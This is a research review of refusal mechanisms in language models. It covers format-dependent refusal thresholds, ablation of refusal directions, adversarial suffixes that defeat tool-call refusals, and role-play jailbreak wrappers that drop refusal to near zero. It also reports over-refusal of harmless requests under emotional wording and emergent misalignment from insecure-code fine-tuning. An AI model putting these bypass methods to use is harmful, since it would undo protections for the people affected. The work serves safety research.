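Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0.2 in conversation and 0.7 for tool calls. The model will usually refuse a request with a projection of 0.5 in conversation but make a tool call when tools are available, and it will usually refuse a request with a projection of 0.9 in both formats. The results followed this pattern. Refusal rates differed between formats by 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of requests with the lowest projections, and by less among the third with the highest.

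The size of the increase in threshold is uncertain. In five models, the conversation threshold was below the projection of every harmful request tested, so its exact value is unknown. Models also represent harm along different directions in the two formats, so a projection of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both, and part of the apparent increase could come from comparing them on a single scale.

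The harmfulness direction in this study is also hard to separate from refusal. The team measured it just before the reply, where its cosine with the refusal direction was 76% to 97% of the maximum that sampling noise would allow. It resembles the direction Arditi and colleagues used to control refusal more than the one Zhao and colleagues measured at the end of the request. The higher threshold may therefore reflect a change in how the model turns an existing refusal signal into a reply, rather than in how recognising harm produces that signal.

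### Partly separate neurons and a common direction

Rodríguez and colleagues next looked for the individual MLP neurons that contribute to the harmfulness direction in each format. They ranked neurons in four late layers by the difference between each one's contribution in conversation and in tool calls, and replaced the activity of the top neurons with its average on harmless requests.

In all seven models without specialised expert subnetworks, disabling the conversation neurons lowered the harmfulness projection in conversation more than disabling the tool-call neurons did, and the reverse held for tool calls. This pattern was clear when the team disabled at least 800 neurons. It did not hold consistently for attention heads, or in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its expert subnetworks.

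The experiment shows that partly separate neurons contribute to the harm signal in each format. But the team measured changes in the harmfulness projection, not in refusals, so the results do not show that each format has a separate mechanism for refusing.

A further test used a single refusal direction for both formats. The team first subtracted each format's average activation, so that the direction would not mainly represent the difference between conversation and tool calls. They then removed different amounts of it:

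$$x' = x - \lambda\,\hat r(\hat r^\top x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the projection remains, and with $\lambda = 1$ none does. Values above 1 reverse its sign. The researchers used only requests that the model refused in both formats, and ignored values of $\lambda$ high enough to stop it from carrying out harmless tasks. They left out Llama-3.1-8B because it refused too few tool requests to begin with. Removing the direction weakened refusal in both formats, but tool-call refusals failed at a lower $\lambda$ in every model where both failed within the usable range.

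A higher threshold for tool calls would explain this result. For example, a request might have a projection of 1 onto the refusal direction, with thresholds of 0.2 in conversation and 0.7 for tool calls. Setting $\lambda = 0.4$ would then lower the projection to 0.6, which would stop the refusal for tool calls but not in conversation, where $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.8.

The direction may also have fitted tool calls better than conversation. Most models answered almost no harmful requests in conversation, so nearly all the examples of compliance used to compute the direction came from tool calls. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore describe the ablation result as suggestive.

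A test with adversarial suffixes avoids this problem because it does not use a refusal direction. With the same limited search in both formats, suffixes stopped all the tested tool-call refusals in Llama-3.1-70B and 20 per cent of those in Gemma-4-12B, but no refusals in conversation in either model. In all seven models, suffixes stopped a larger share of refusals in tool calls than in conversation, although the test used only 8 to 12 requests per model and the search targeted a different form of compliance in each format. The experiments cannot show which stage of training made tool-call refusals weaker.

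### Refusal in models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before their final reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) asked whether refusal is determined before this reasoning starts or during it. They studied Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model.

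In DeepSeek's Llama-based model and GPT-OSS-20B, the written reasoning affects whether the model refuses. For each request, the researchers generated up to five passages of reasoning and five replies to each passage. They scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Fixing the reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek's model and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. If the models had decided whether to refuse before they began to reason, replies to the same passage would have varied as much as replies to different ones.

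In DeepSeek's Llama-based model, the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, the average score was 0.00 when the opening described someone asking the question and 0.98 when it treated the question as the model's own puzzle. DeepSeek's Qwen-based model responded similarly to the same sentences. Across the other examples, openings that mentioned a user or a question also mostly led to refusals. The model may be more likely to refuse when its reasoning presents it as an assistant answering someone else, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

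They also computed two refusal directions for each model. The prompt-level direction is the difference in mean activation at the assistant-start tokens between prompts the model consistently refused and prompts it consistently answered. The reasoning-level direction is the difference in mean activation between passages of reasoning that always led to refusal and passages that always led to compliance, averaged over every token of the reasoning. The best layers for this direction were four to eight layers later than those for the prompt-level direction.

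The table shows the effect of removing each direction on 487 prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted an average score below 0.4 as a refusal.

| Model | Refused, no intervention | Refused, prompt-level direction removed | Refused, reasoning-level direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
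| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Removing either direction eliminated most refusals, although the cosine similarity between the two was generally low. The low similarity doesn't establish two separate mechanisms, because removing one direction may still weaken the other in later layers. But a direction computed from the prompt alone doesn't fully capture refusal in these models, especially in DeepSeek's Llama-based model.

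These refusal rates overstate how reliably the intervention worked. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, average compliance scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, so many replies fell well short of full compliance. Removing the reasoning-level direction usually lowered scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests, typically by 5 to 30 per cent. This was a much larger loss than Arditi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish its reasoning in 40 per cent of attempts on the 24 prompts when the prompt-level direction was removed.

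Each sentence a model writes while reasoning becomes part of the text it continues, so the refusal mechanism receives new input. When GPT-OSS-20B was given a request about an illegal drug laboratory, its reasoning normally cited a policy against such help, and it then refused. After the reasoning-level direction was removed, its reasoning suggested that the user might be a scientist, and it then complied.

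### Emotional wording can increase refusal

Changing how a user presents a request can also make refusal more likely. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added first-person statements of emotion to the start of requests without changing the task. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 17.2 to 21.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 6.3 to 22.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The refusal rate on harmful requests showed no consistent change.

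Some of the increase may come from replies that comfort the user without doing the task, which the researchers count as a form of over-refusal. But the emotional statements also shifted activations towards refusal before the reply began, so refusal can become more likely even when the request is no more harmful.

Miao and colleagues tried to reverse the effect of the emotional wording in Llama. Moving the activations back along a single refusal direction lowered refusals of harmless requests from 21.4 to 17.2 per cent. Reversing the change across 32 refusal-related features, at a matched strength, lowered them to 7.3 per cent. Emotional wording may therefore affect refusal partly through features that the single direction misses, although the two methods gave similar results in a gentler version of the test in Qwen.

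### How formats can share a direction but differ in refusal

In a simple model of these results, a chat model refuses a request in format $f$ when

$$\hat r^\top x_f > \theta_f$$

Here $\hat r$ is a refusal direction common to all formats, $x_f$ is the activation that the request produces in format $f$, and $\theta_f$ is that format's threshold. Changing the format can prevent a refusal by lowering the projection $\hat r^\top x_f$, raising $\theta_f$, or both. Removing $\hat r$ could reduce refusals in every format, even if the formats initially had very different refusal rates. Similarly, removing the English refusal direction also removed refusals in languages where models normally refused less often.

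The multiple-choice results in Llama suggest that the refusal signal is weaker and that answer letters partly compete with it near the output. The tool-call results point more towards a higher threshold for refusal, but the signal may also change, since the harmfulness directions differ. In reasoning models, the signal can also change while the model is writing.

Activation addition could help distinguish a weaker refusal signal from a higher threshold for refusing. Suppose a request in conversation has a projection of 1 onto the refusal direction, and the model refuses above 0.4. If another format lowers the projection to 0.3 but leaves the threshold alone, adding 0.7 restores the original projection and the refusal. If the format instead leaves the projection at 1 but raises the threshold to 1.2, the experimenter has to add more than 0.2, taking the projection above its value in conversation,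 to get a refusal.

A role-play wrapper usually contains both a persona and instructions for the response. Instructions about the form of a reply can weaken refusal by themselves, so an experiment to measure the persona's effect should compare the full wrapper with one that keeps the same response instructions but leaves the model as the Assistant.

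## What per-character and model-wide safety would each predict

Changing the format of a request leaves the Assistant as the speaker, but role-play also changes the speaker. How a change of speaker should affect refusal depends on what the model learned in post-training.

| Account | What the model learned | What should happen when it plays a pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-character | The Assistant refuses harmful requests | It refuses only if this pirate would probably refuse |
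| Model-wide | Harmful requests lead to refusal, whoever is speaking | It refuses about as often as the Assistant |
| Gated | Harmful requests lead to refusal through one mechanism, which the character can weaken or strengthen | It refuses through the Assistant's mechanism, but more or less often |

### Refusal as a trait of the Assistant

The per-character account draws mainly on the persona selection model, in which Marks and colleagues treat post-training as a kind of inference about who the Assistant is. After pretraining, the Assistant could be any of many characters, some more probable than others. Each training example then raises the probability of the characters who would have given that reply:

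$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{request, reply}) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{request, character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

Suppose the Assistant is equally likely to be a careful professional, who would refuse a harmful request 90 per cent of the time, or an obedient servant, who would refuse it 10 per cent of the time. A single refusal in training raises the probability that the Assistant is the professional from 50 to 90 per cent. But that refusal is not evidence about how pirates behave, so when the model plays a pirate, it should remain as willing to help with a crime as the pirates in its pretraining data.

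Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they don't claim that the model always stays in character. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from a reply depends on what the reply implies about the speaker. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm humans. The same code doesn't have this broad effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it then implies obedience rather than malice. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model used German when told to respond as Pangolin. A behaviour can therefore attach to a named character,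 although answering in German is very different from refusing a harmful request.

The other characters also seem to survive post-training. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimensions along which characters vary were nearly identical in Gemma 2 27B and its base model. They conclude that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there.

Safety training also spreads to categories it didn't cover, which fits both the per-character and the model-wide account. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started from a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Fine-tuning it on only two categories, harassment and illegal activity, also made it safer in categories left out of the training data. The per-character account predicts this because a person who declines to help with harassment probably has other scruples too. The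 model-wide account predicts it because a general link between harm and refusal would also cover new categories. Only a test with other characters could distinguish the two accounts.

### One set of weights for every character

The case for the model-wide account starts from the fact that a model has no separate weights for the Assistant. Training on the Assistant's replies changes weights that the model also uses to play other characters, such as pirates.

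A single layer shows how this could work. Suppose the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. A training step on an Assistant reply with input $x_A$ changes $W$ by $u x_A^\top$, where $u$ is a change in output that makes the trained reply more probable. If the model later plays a pirate, with input $x_P$, the layer's output changes by

$$u\,(x_A^\top x_P)$$

The effect on the pirate therefore depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Suppose each input has three numbers, representing harm, the Assistant and a pirate. A harmful request to the Assistant is then (1, 1, 0), and the same request to the pirate is (1, 0, 1). The first input's dot product with itself is 2 and its dot product with the second is 1, so the pirate gets half as much push towards refusal as the Assistant.

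Post-training also includes harmless requests that the Assistant answers, with the input (0, 1, 0). A step of equal size away from refusal on this input cancels the weight on the Assistant, leaving only the weight on harm:

$$u(1, 1, 0)^\top - u(0, 1, 0)^\top = u(1, 0, 0)^\top$$

If safety is model-wide, a harmful request pushes the pirate towards refusal exactly as much as it pushes the Assistant. The Assistant is the speaker in both refusals and answers, so its presence doesn't help predict refusal, and training does little to make refusal depend on it. But real networks have many nonlinear layers, and pretraining may have made the pirate more likely to comply, so refusal could transfer to the pirate much less completely.

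Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, show that narrow training can affect many characters at once. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, then had them answer a questionnaire about moral attitudes as 100 different characters, using ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 73 per cent after. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the share to 48 per cent, so much of the change did not depend on the code being insecure. The questionnaire did not measure refusal.

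Shared weights don't guarantee that a behaviour will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), training every layer on one domain changed behaviour in other domains by a predictable amount, while training only the last three layers could teach the behaviour without unsafe transfer. The study compared domains rather than characters, but a similar separation between characters is possible.

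Tests on text in which the Assistant is not speaking provide more direct support. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon, without any dialogue format, and it always changed the subject. In another test, the model had to continue a user's turn describing a coin flip that would assign the Assistant either a probability problem or a harmful programming task. It gave the outcome that led to the probability problem an 88 per cent chance and the other 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

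Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote for a speaker other than the Assistant. One explanation is something like a content filter on all output. Another is what Marks and colleagues call persona leakage, where the Assistant's traits become more likely in every character the model plays. Persona leakage would make it harder to distinguish the per-character and model-wide accounts, because a trait learned for one character could appear in all of them.

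### A shared mechanism that depends on the character

The gated account combines parts of both arguments. Post-training may create a single link between harm and refusal, since all characters share the same weights, while the character affects how strongly that link acts. A model playing a pirate would then have the same link as when it plays the Assistant, but the link would act more weakly.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhong and Li, who cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent by steering it towards a compliant persona, and restored refusal by removing the persona direction. A "Safety Monitor" persona had the opposite effect in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), raising refusal on JailbreakBench from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. But a prompt that describes a safety monitor is close to an instruction to refuse, so the model may simply have been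 following instructions.

The persona selection model can support the gated account too, because a model can play a pirate without replacing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one character plays another. If the model treats the pirate as a role performed by the Assistant, the Assistant's scruples should still apply, though perhaps less strictly. Lu and colleagues observed something similar with roles close to the Assistant. A model told to be a lawyer typically offered legal advice while still calling itself a language model. The per-character account makes its clearest prediction for characters that completely replace the Assistant.

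### Three meanings of where safety is "stored"

"Where does a model store safety?" could mean where it detects harm, where it produces a refusal, or what determines whether the refusal mechanism acts.

| Account | Recognising harm | Producing a refusal | Deciding whether the mechanism acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-character | can be shared | separate, or a shared output with separately learned triggers | the traits of each character |
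| Model-wide | shared | shared | the strength of the harm signal |
| Gated | shared | shared | the harm signal and the character |

All three accounts allow characters to share the recognition of harm, since base models already represent harmful and harmless requests differently. If the harmfulness direction stays active during role-play, that rules out a failure to recognise harm as the reason the model didn't refuse, but it doesn't favour any of the accounts.

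### Removing two refusal directions in two settings

Experimenters could test whether the same mechanism produces refusals across characters by computing two directions. The plain direction would be the difference in mean activations between refused and answered requests to the Assistant. The role-play direction would be the same difference within role-play, with the same wrapper around both sets of requests so that the character's effect cancels out. Experimenters would then ablate each direction in both settings, and ablate random directions as a control.

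The percentages below are invented refusal rates on harmful requests.

| Account and setting | Nothing removed | Random direction removed | Plain direction removed | Role-play direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-character, plain | 96 | 95 | 6 | 90 |
| Per-character, role-play | 60 | 58 | 55 | 8 |
| Model-wide, plain | 96 | 95 | 6 | 9 |
| Model-wide, role-play | 92 | 90 | 7 | 6 |
| Gated, plain | 96 | 95 | 6 | 9 |
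| Gated, role-play | 60 | 58 | 4 | 5 |

These rows use the version of the per-character account in which each character produces refusals separately. Each direction then works only in its own setting. If characters share the production of refusals, both directions work in both settings. A transfer score expresses this as a single number:

$$T = \frac{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{own}}}$$

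Here $R_{\text{random}}$ is the refusal rate after removing a random direction, $R_{\text{own}}$ the rate after removing the direction from the same setting, and $R_{\text{other}}$ the rate after removing the direction from the other setting. In role-play, $T$ is $3/50 = 0.06$ for the per-character numbers, $83/84 = 0.99$ for the model-wide numbers, and $54/53 = 1.02$ for the gated numbers. With 200 requests in each cell, the standard error of each rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, so differences this large would be clear.

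The refusal rate before any intervention can distinguish the model-wide account from the gated one, but the transfer score cannot. In this example, the refusal rate in role-play is 92 per cent on the model-wide account and 60 per cent on the gated account. This comparison still requires a control for the wrapper's other effects, such as instructions about the form of the reply.

The results could also be asymmetric. Suppose that removing the plain direction stopped refusals in both settings, but removing the role-play direction stopped them only in role-play. That would suggest that refusing as a pirate depends on both the Assistant's mechanism and something else, such as a representation of what this pirate would object to.

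The experimenters would also have to separate refusals made in character from those in which the model drops the role. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", a mechanism created in post-training that selects which character speaks. If a harmful request caused a router to switch back to the Assistant, most refusals collected during role-play would be the Assistant's. The role-play direction would then be a second estimate of the plain direction, and $T$ would be close to 1 even if the pirate had no refusal mechanism of its own.

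Researchers may struggle to collect enough in-character refusals. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, models refused at most 10.4 per cent of harmful requests under role-play, averaged over four wrappers. At that rate, 500 requests would yield about 52 refusals, including any in which the model dropped the role. More scrupulous characters would refuse more often, but results from them might not apply to villains.

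Two literature searches found no study that has run the full two-by-two experiment on role-play. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* comes closest. It computes a direction from plain prompts and ablates it on plain prompts. In role-play, it restores refusal by adding back a difference that the role-play wrapper had weakened. Neither test removes a direction computed from role-play refusals.

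### Why a shared direction does not establish model-wide safety

Even if both directions worked in both settings, characters might share only the last step in producing a refusal. The model could have learned separately, for each character, which requests trigger that step. Removing the refusal direction would then stop refusals in every character, but a character that hadn't learned to treat a harmful request as a trigger would not refuse it, even with the direction intact.

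This is plausible because the channel does not seem to be specific to harm. Different kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of information, share a component. Pretraining data also contains many characters who decline things for their own reasons.

Suppose the refusal signal for character $c$ is a weighted sum of features $f_j$ of the request $x$:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, f_j(x)$$

The model refuses when $s_c$ exceeds 0.5. On the model-wide account, every character has the same weights. With separately learned triggers, each character has its own. On the gated account, each character has the Assistant's weights $w_j$ multiplied by a single number $g_c$:

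$$s_c(x) = g_c \sum_j w_j\, f_j(x)$$

Suppose the features are harm and disloyalty to one's crew. The Assistant has a weight of 1 on harm and 0.2 on disloyalty. A pirate with his own triggers has weights of 0.3 and 0.9, and a gated pirate has the Assistant's weights multiplied by 0.3, which gives 0.3 and 0.06.

| Request | Assistant | Pirate with his own triggers | Gated pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
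| Harmful, loyal | 1.0, refuses | 0.3, answers | 0.3, answers |
| Harmless, disloyal | 0.2, answers | 0.9, refuses | 0.06, answers |

Ablating the shared direction sets every signal in the table to zero and stops all the refusals. $T$ would therefore be close to 1 even for the pirate with his own triggers, whose safety does not come from the Assistant's training.

We also can't safely infer separate mechanisms from a failure to refuse in role-play. Both pirates have a signal of 0.3 and answer the harmful request, but the gated pirate answers because a shared mechanism receives too little input.

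Comparing how readily each character refuses different requests could tell these cases apart. If a gate multiplies every signal by the same amount, the order of requests from most to least readily refused should be the same for the pirate as for the Assistant. Separate triggers can change the order, as they do in the table. The test would need many requests that differ in more than how harmful they are, because triggers that both respond to harm would produce similar orders.

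A more direct test would be to train the Assistant to refuse something new. Experimenters could teach a model to decline questions about cheese in ordinary conversation, then ask it about cheese while it plays a pirate. Pirates in the pretraining data have no reason to avoid the subject, so if the pirate also declined, the refusal must have carried over from the Assistant's training.

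## What role-play prompts change between the request and the reply

A role-play wrapper might make a model comply by hiding the harm in a request, or it might leave the harm recognisable and weaken its effect on the reply. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested which happens by measuring activations at the request and again at the assistant-start tokens.

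### Refusal in four professional roles

The team tested four chat models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used safety test, and 400 from HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both versions in four role-play prompts, which cast the model as an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security tester imitating an attacker, and a historian of security breaches. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models refused, averaged over the four role-play prompts.

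| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 5.9 | 54.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 4.2 | 41.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates fell in every model, from between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent to between 0 and 10.4 per cent. The historian wrapper left the most refusals, at 13 to 21 per cent in the first three models, while the academic wrapper left almost none.

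These wrappers test only a mild form of role-play. All four roles are professionals with a plausible reason to discuss an attack, and none has values that clearly conflict with the Assistant's. A model could write a threat analyst's report while staying in the role of the Assistant, which would be harder if it were playing a villain. The results therefore provide little evidence about fictional characters.

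The plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models also included a short system message calling the model a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. Removing this message could have caused some of the drop in refusals, but not Gemma's drop, since Gemma had no system message in either condition.

Gemma's low refusal rate on plain prompts probably reflects the scoring method. For the first three models, Chowdhury and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases. In a separate test on 257 of the AdvBench requests, language models judged the replies, and Gemma's refusal rate was 98.8 per cent. The phrase search seems to have missed many of Gemma's refusals. The researchers also used that search to sort requests for their activation measurements.

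### The persona alone has little effect

To see which parts of a wrapper matter, the researchers divided each one into a persona, a scenario around the request, and response instructions after it. They tested all eight combinations with the same system message. The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

| Parts of the wrapper present | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Other replies |
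|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Response instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Persona and response instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and response instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

Giving the model a professional role lowered the refusal rate by less than 5 percentage points, while a scenario and response instructions without a persona lowered it by 54 points. Much of the apparent effect of playing a character therefore comes from other parts of the prompt. This fits the multiple-choice results, where an instruction about the form of the answer mattered more than the role in the system prompt.

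The persona had a larger effect in combination. Adding it to the other two parts cut refusal from 23.7 to 4.4 per cent. With Qwen3 included, it raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 points, with a range of 10.8 to 14.0 from sampling error alone. Errors by the judges could change this estimate much more, because they marked about one reply in six as uncertain. If those uncertain judgements and the "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's effect could be negative, but the large effects of the scenario and response instructions would still be positive.

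### Measuring how much of a contrast survives

Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how well the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones inside the wrappers. The contrast $r$ is the difference in means between harmful and harmless plain prompts, and the contrast $\delta$ is the same difference with the wrapper around both. Since the wrapper is identical on both sides, any shift it causes in both equally cancels out. The projection score compares the two contrasts:

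$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $r = (4, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$. The numerator is $0.5 \times 4 + 1 \times 0 = 2$ and the denominator, the squared length of $r$, is 16, so $\rho = 0.125$. Along the direction that separates plain requests, the wrapped contrast is an eighth as strong as the plain one. A score of 1 would mean it had kept its full strength.

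The researchers calculated one score from all the tokens of the request and another from the assistant-start tokens. They used only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and separated those it answered in role-play from those it still refused. The table gives scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal survived | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal survived |
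|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

When the role-play wrapper removed a refusal, the three models with both lost and surviving refusals kept 75 to 80 per cent of the plain contrast at the request but only 9 to 14 per cent at the assistant-start tokens. When the refusal survived, the assistant-start score was 0.26 to 0.30. The request score was similar in both cases, so it does not explain which refusals survived. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where assistant-start scores were 0.17 to 0.25 for lost refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 for surviving ones.

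The team calls this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link that carries information about harm from the request to the reply, but the measurements do not show it directly. A high score at the request is partly unavoidable, because the harmful and harmless requests contain different words and the wrapper leaves those words in place. Response instructions also come after the request, and a transformer's activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the instructions can change activations at the assistant-start tokens but not at the request.

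A low projection score can mean that a contrast has shrunk or that it has turned away from $r$. In the example, $\delta$ has 28 per cent of the length of $r$ and a cosine similarity of 0.45 with it, and the product of the two is 0.125. Both changes occurred in the models. For Llama's lost refusals on AdvBench, the assistant-start contrast had 29 per cent of its plain length and a cosine of 0.47 with the plain contrast. The contrast at the request had 99 per cent of its plain length and a cosine of 0.81. Shrinkage was a more reliable sign of a lost refusal than turning was. The contrast had shrunk more for lost refusals than for surviving ones in all 20 comparisons, but had turned further in only 13.

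### What the surviving refusals suggest

When a model still refuses in role-play, its scores on the plain-prompt contrast are higher. This suggests that refusals in role-play depend at least partly on the signal that produces ordinary refusals. If the model used a separate mechanism to refuse in role-play, there would be no particular reason to expect higher scores.

But even the surviving refusals had on average only 26 to 40 per cent of the plain contrast, depending on the model and benchmark, so something else may also have contributed. It could be a signal specific to the character, in the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $r$. The projection score excludes that part, which in the example has a length of 1, twice that of the part the score measures.

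The comparison is also correlational. Both groups used the same wrapper but different requests, and the model may have kept refusing the most blatant ones, so a difference between the groups could come from the requests themselves. The score may also partly reflect the outcome rather than its cause. The plain contrast compares requests that the model is about to refuse with requests it will mostly answer. If the model is about to answer both versions in role-play, the part of the contrast that comes from refusing versus answering will disappear, whatever led the model to comply.

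Surviving refusals were also scarce. On AdvBench, the academic wrapper removed 453 of Llama's refusals and left only four. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using one plain contrast for both groups, computed from separate requests, and excluded wrappers with few surviving refusals. The gap in assistant-start scores remained, at 0.22 to 0.45 depending on the model, benchmark and cut-off, so small groups and the choice of $r$ are unlikely to have caused it.

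The larger Llama-3.1-70B gave a more balanced comparison because it still refused 64.8 per cent of AdvBench requests in the security-tester wrapper. Its assistant-start score, averaged over all layers, was 0.17 for requests it still refused and 0.07 for requests it now answered harmfully. Role-play prompts that the team generated automatically, following a system called GUARD, also produced low scores. In the three smaller models, successful prompts of this kind scored 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 at the assistant-start tokens.

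### A smaller contrast or a higher threshold

Because the projection score measures a difference between two averages, it cannot show which of them moved. Suppose plain harmful requests have an average projection of 5 onto the refusal direction and plain harmless ones have 1. Either of these changes would reduce the contrast from 4 to 0.5:

| Prompts | Harmful | Harmless | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
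| Plain | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Role-play, refusal signal falls | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Role-play, both requests seem harmful | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the refusal signal falls to 1.5, the model may comply because the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. If the signal stays at 5, the model would comply only if the role-play wrapper had raised the threshold for refusing, as tool calls seem to do.

Both requests could plausibly seem harmful, because these wrappers surround even a harmless request with talk of attacks. In one test, Llama received harmless requests with the scenario and response instructions from the security-tester wrapper. The judge rated 31.4 per cent of its replies as harmful and only 14.3 per cent as useful. The prompts could therefore have moved the harmless requests towards the harmful ones, as well as moving the harmful ones towards the harmless.

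### Restoring the plain contrast

To test whether the assistant-start activations affect refusal in role-play, Chowdhury and colleagues added back the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts:

$$x' = x + \alpha(r - \delta)$$

The researchers added a vector at the assistant-start tokens, in one layer at a time, and used $\alpha$ to set its strength. For example, if $r = (4, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$, they add $r - \delta = (3.5, -1)$ at $\alpha = 1$.

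At the best settings, refusal returned for all affected requests in Llama with every wrapper and benchmark, for 76 to 100 per cent in Gemma, and for 71 to 100 per cent in Qwen2.5. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by about 100 percentage points with the security-tester and historian wrappers, but by only 0.2 points with the military one. These results are exploratory because the researchers used the same requests to compute the vectors, choose the settings and measure the effect.

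The best results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 also used 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference. They show that adding enough of this difference makes the models refuse in role-play, but not that its absence fully explains why they complied. The multiples above 1 could be a sign of a higher threshold for refusal, or they could result from choosing the settings that produced the most refusals.

The vector $r - \delta$ is probably close to an ordinary refusal direction. When $\delta$ is small, subtracting it barely changes $r$. The average lengths and cosines in Llama's late layers imply a cosine similarity of about 0.96 between $r - \delta$ and $r$. The vector $r$ is built much like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, as a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests just before the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report the cosine between their contrast and that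 direction, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

If the overlap is large, the result amounts to activation addition during role-play, using a direction that comes mainly from plain prompts. It would show that the Assistant's refusal direction can also produce refusals when the prompt assigns another role. That would count against the version of the per-character account in which each character needs its own refusal direction. But the researchers did not record whether the professional or the Assistant was speaking in the restored refusals, and the model may have dropped the role.

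Activation addition also does not show what the model normally uses to refuse requests. Testing that would require ablating $r$ in role-play prompts that the model still refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues ablated it only in plain prompts, where up to 96.8 per cent of previously refused requests no longer drew a refusal. Even that result needs caution because the most effective settings reversed the component along $r$ instead of just removing it. In Qwen3, the same kind of edit lowered refusal on AdvBench by at most 6.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B would be a good model for the role-play test, since it still refused more than 300 requests in role-play.

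### Testing the edits on other requests

The researchers also tested edits on requests they had not used to compute the vectors. For each part of a wrapper, they averaged the assistant-start activations with and without that part, then shifted the activations towards the average without it. They fixed the layers and strengths before testing 258 further AdvBench requests, although at least some earlier analyses in the project had already used 230 of them.

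The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, averaged over the military and security-tester wrappers.

| Part whose effect they reversed | Rest of the wrapper | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | response instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Response instructions | scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | persona and response instructions | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
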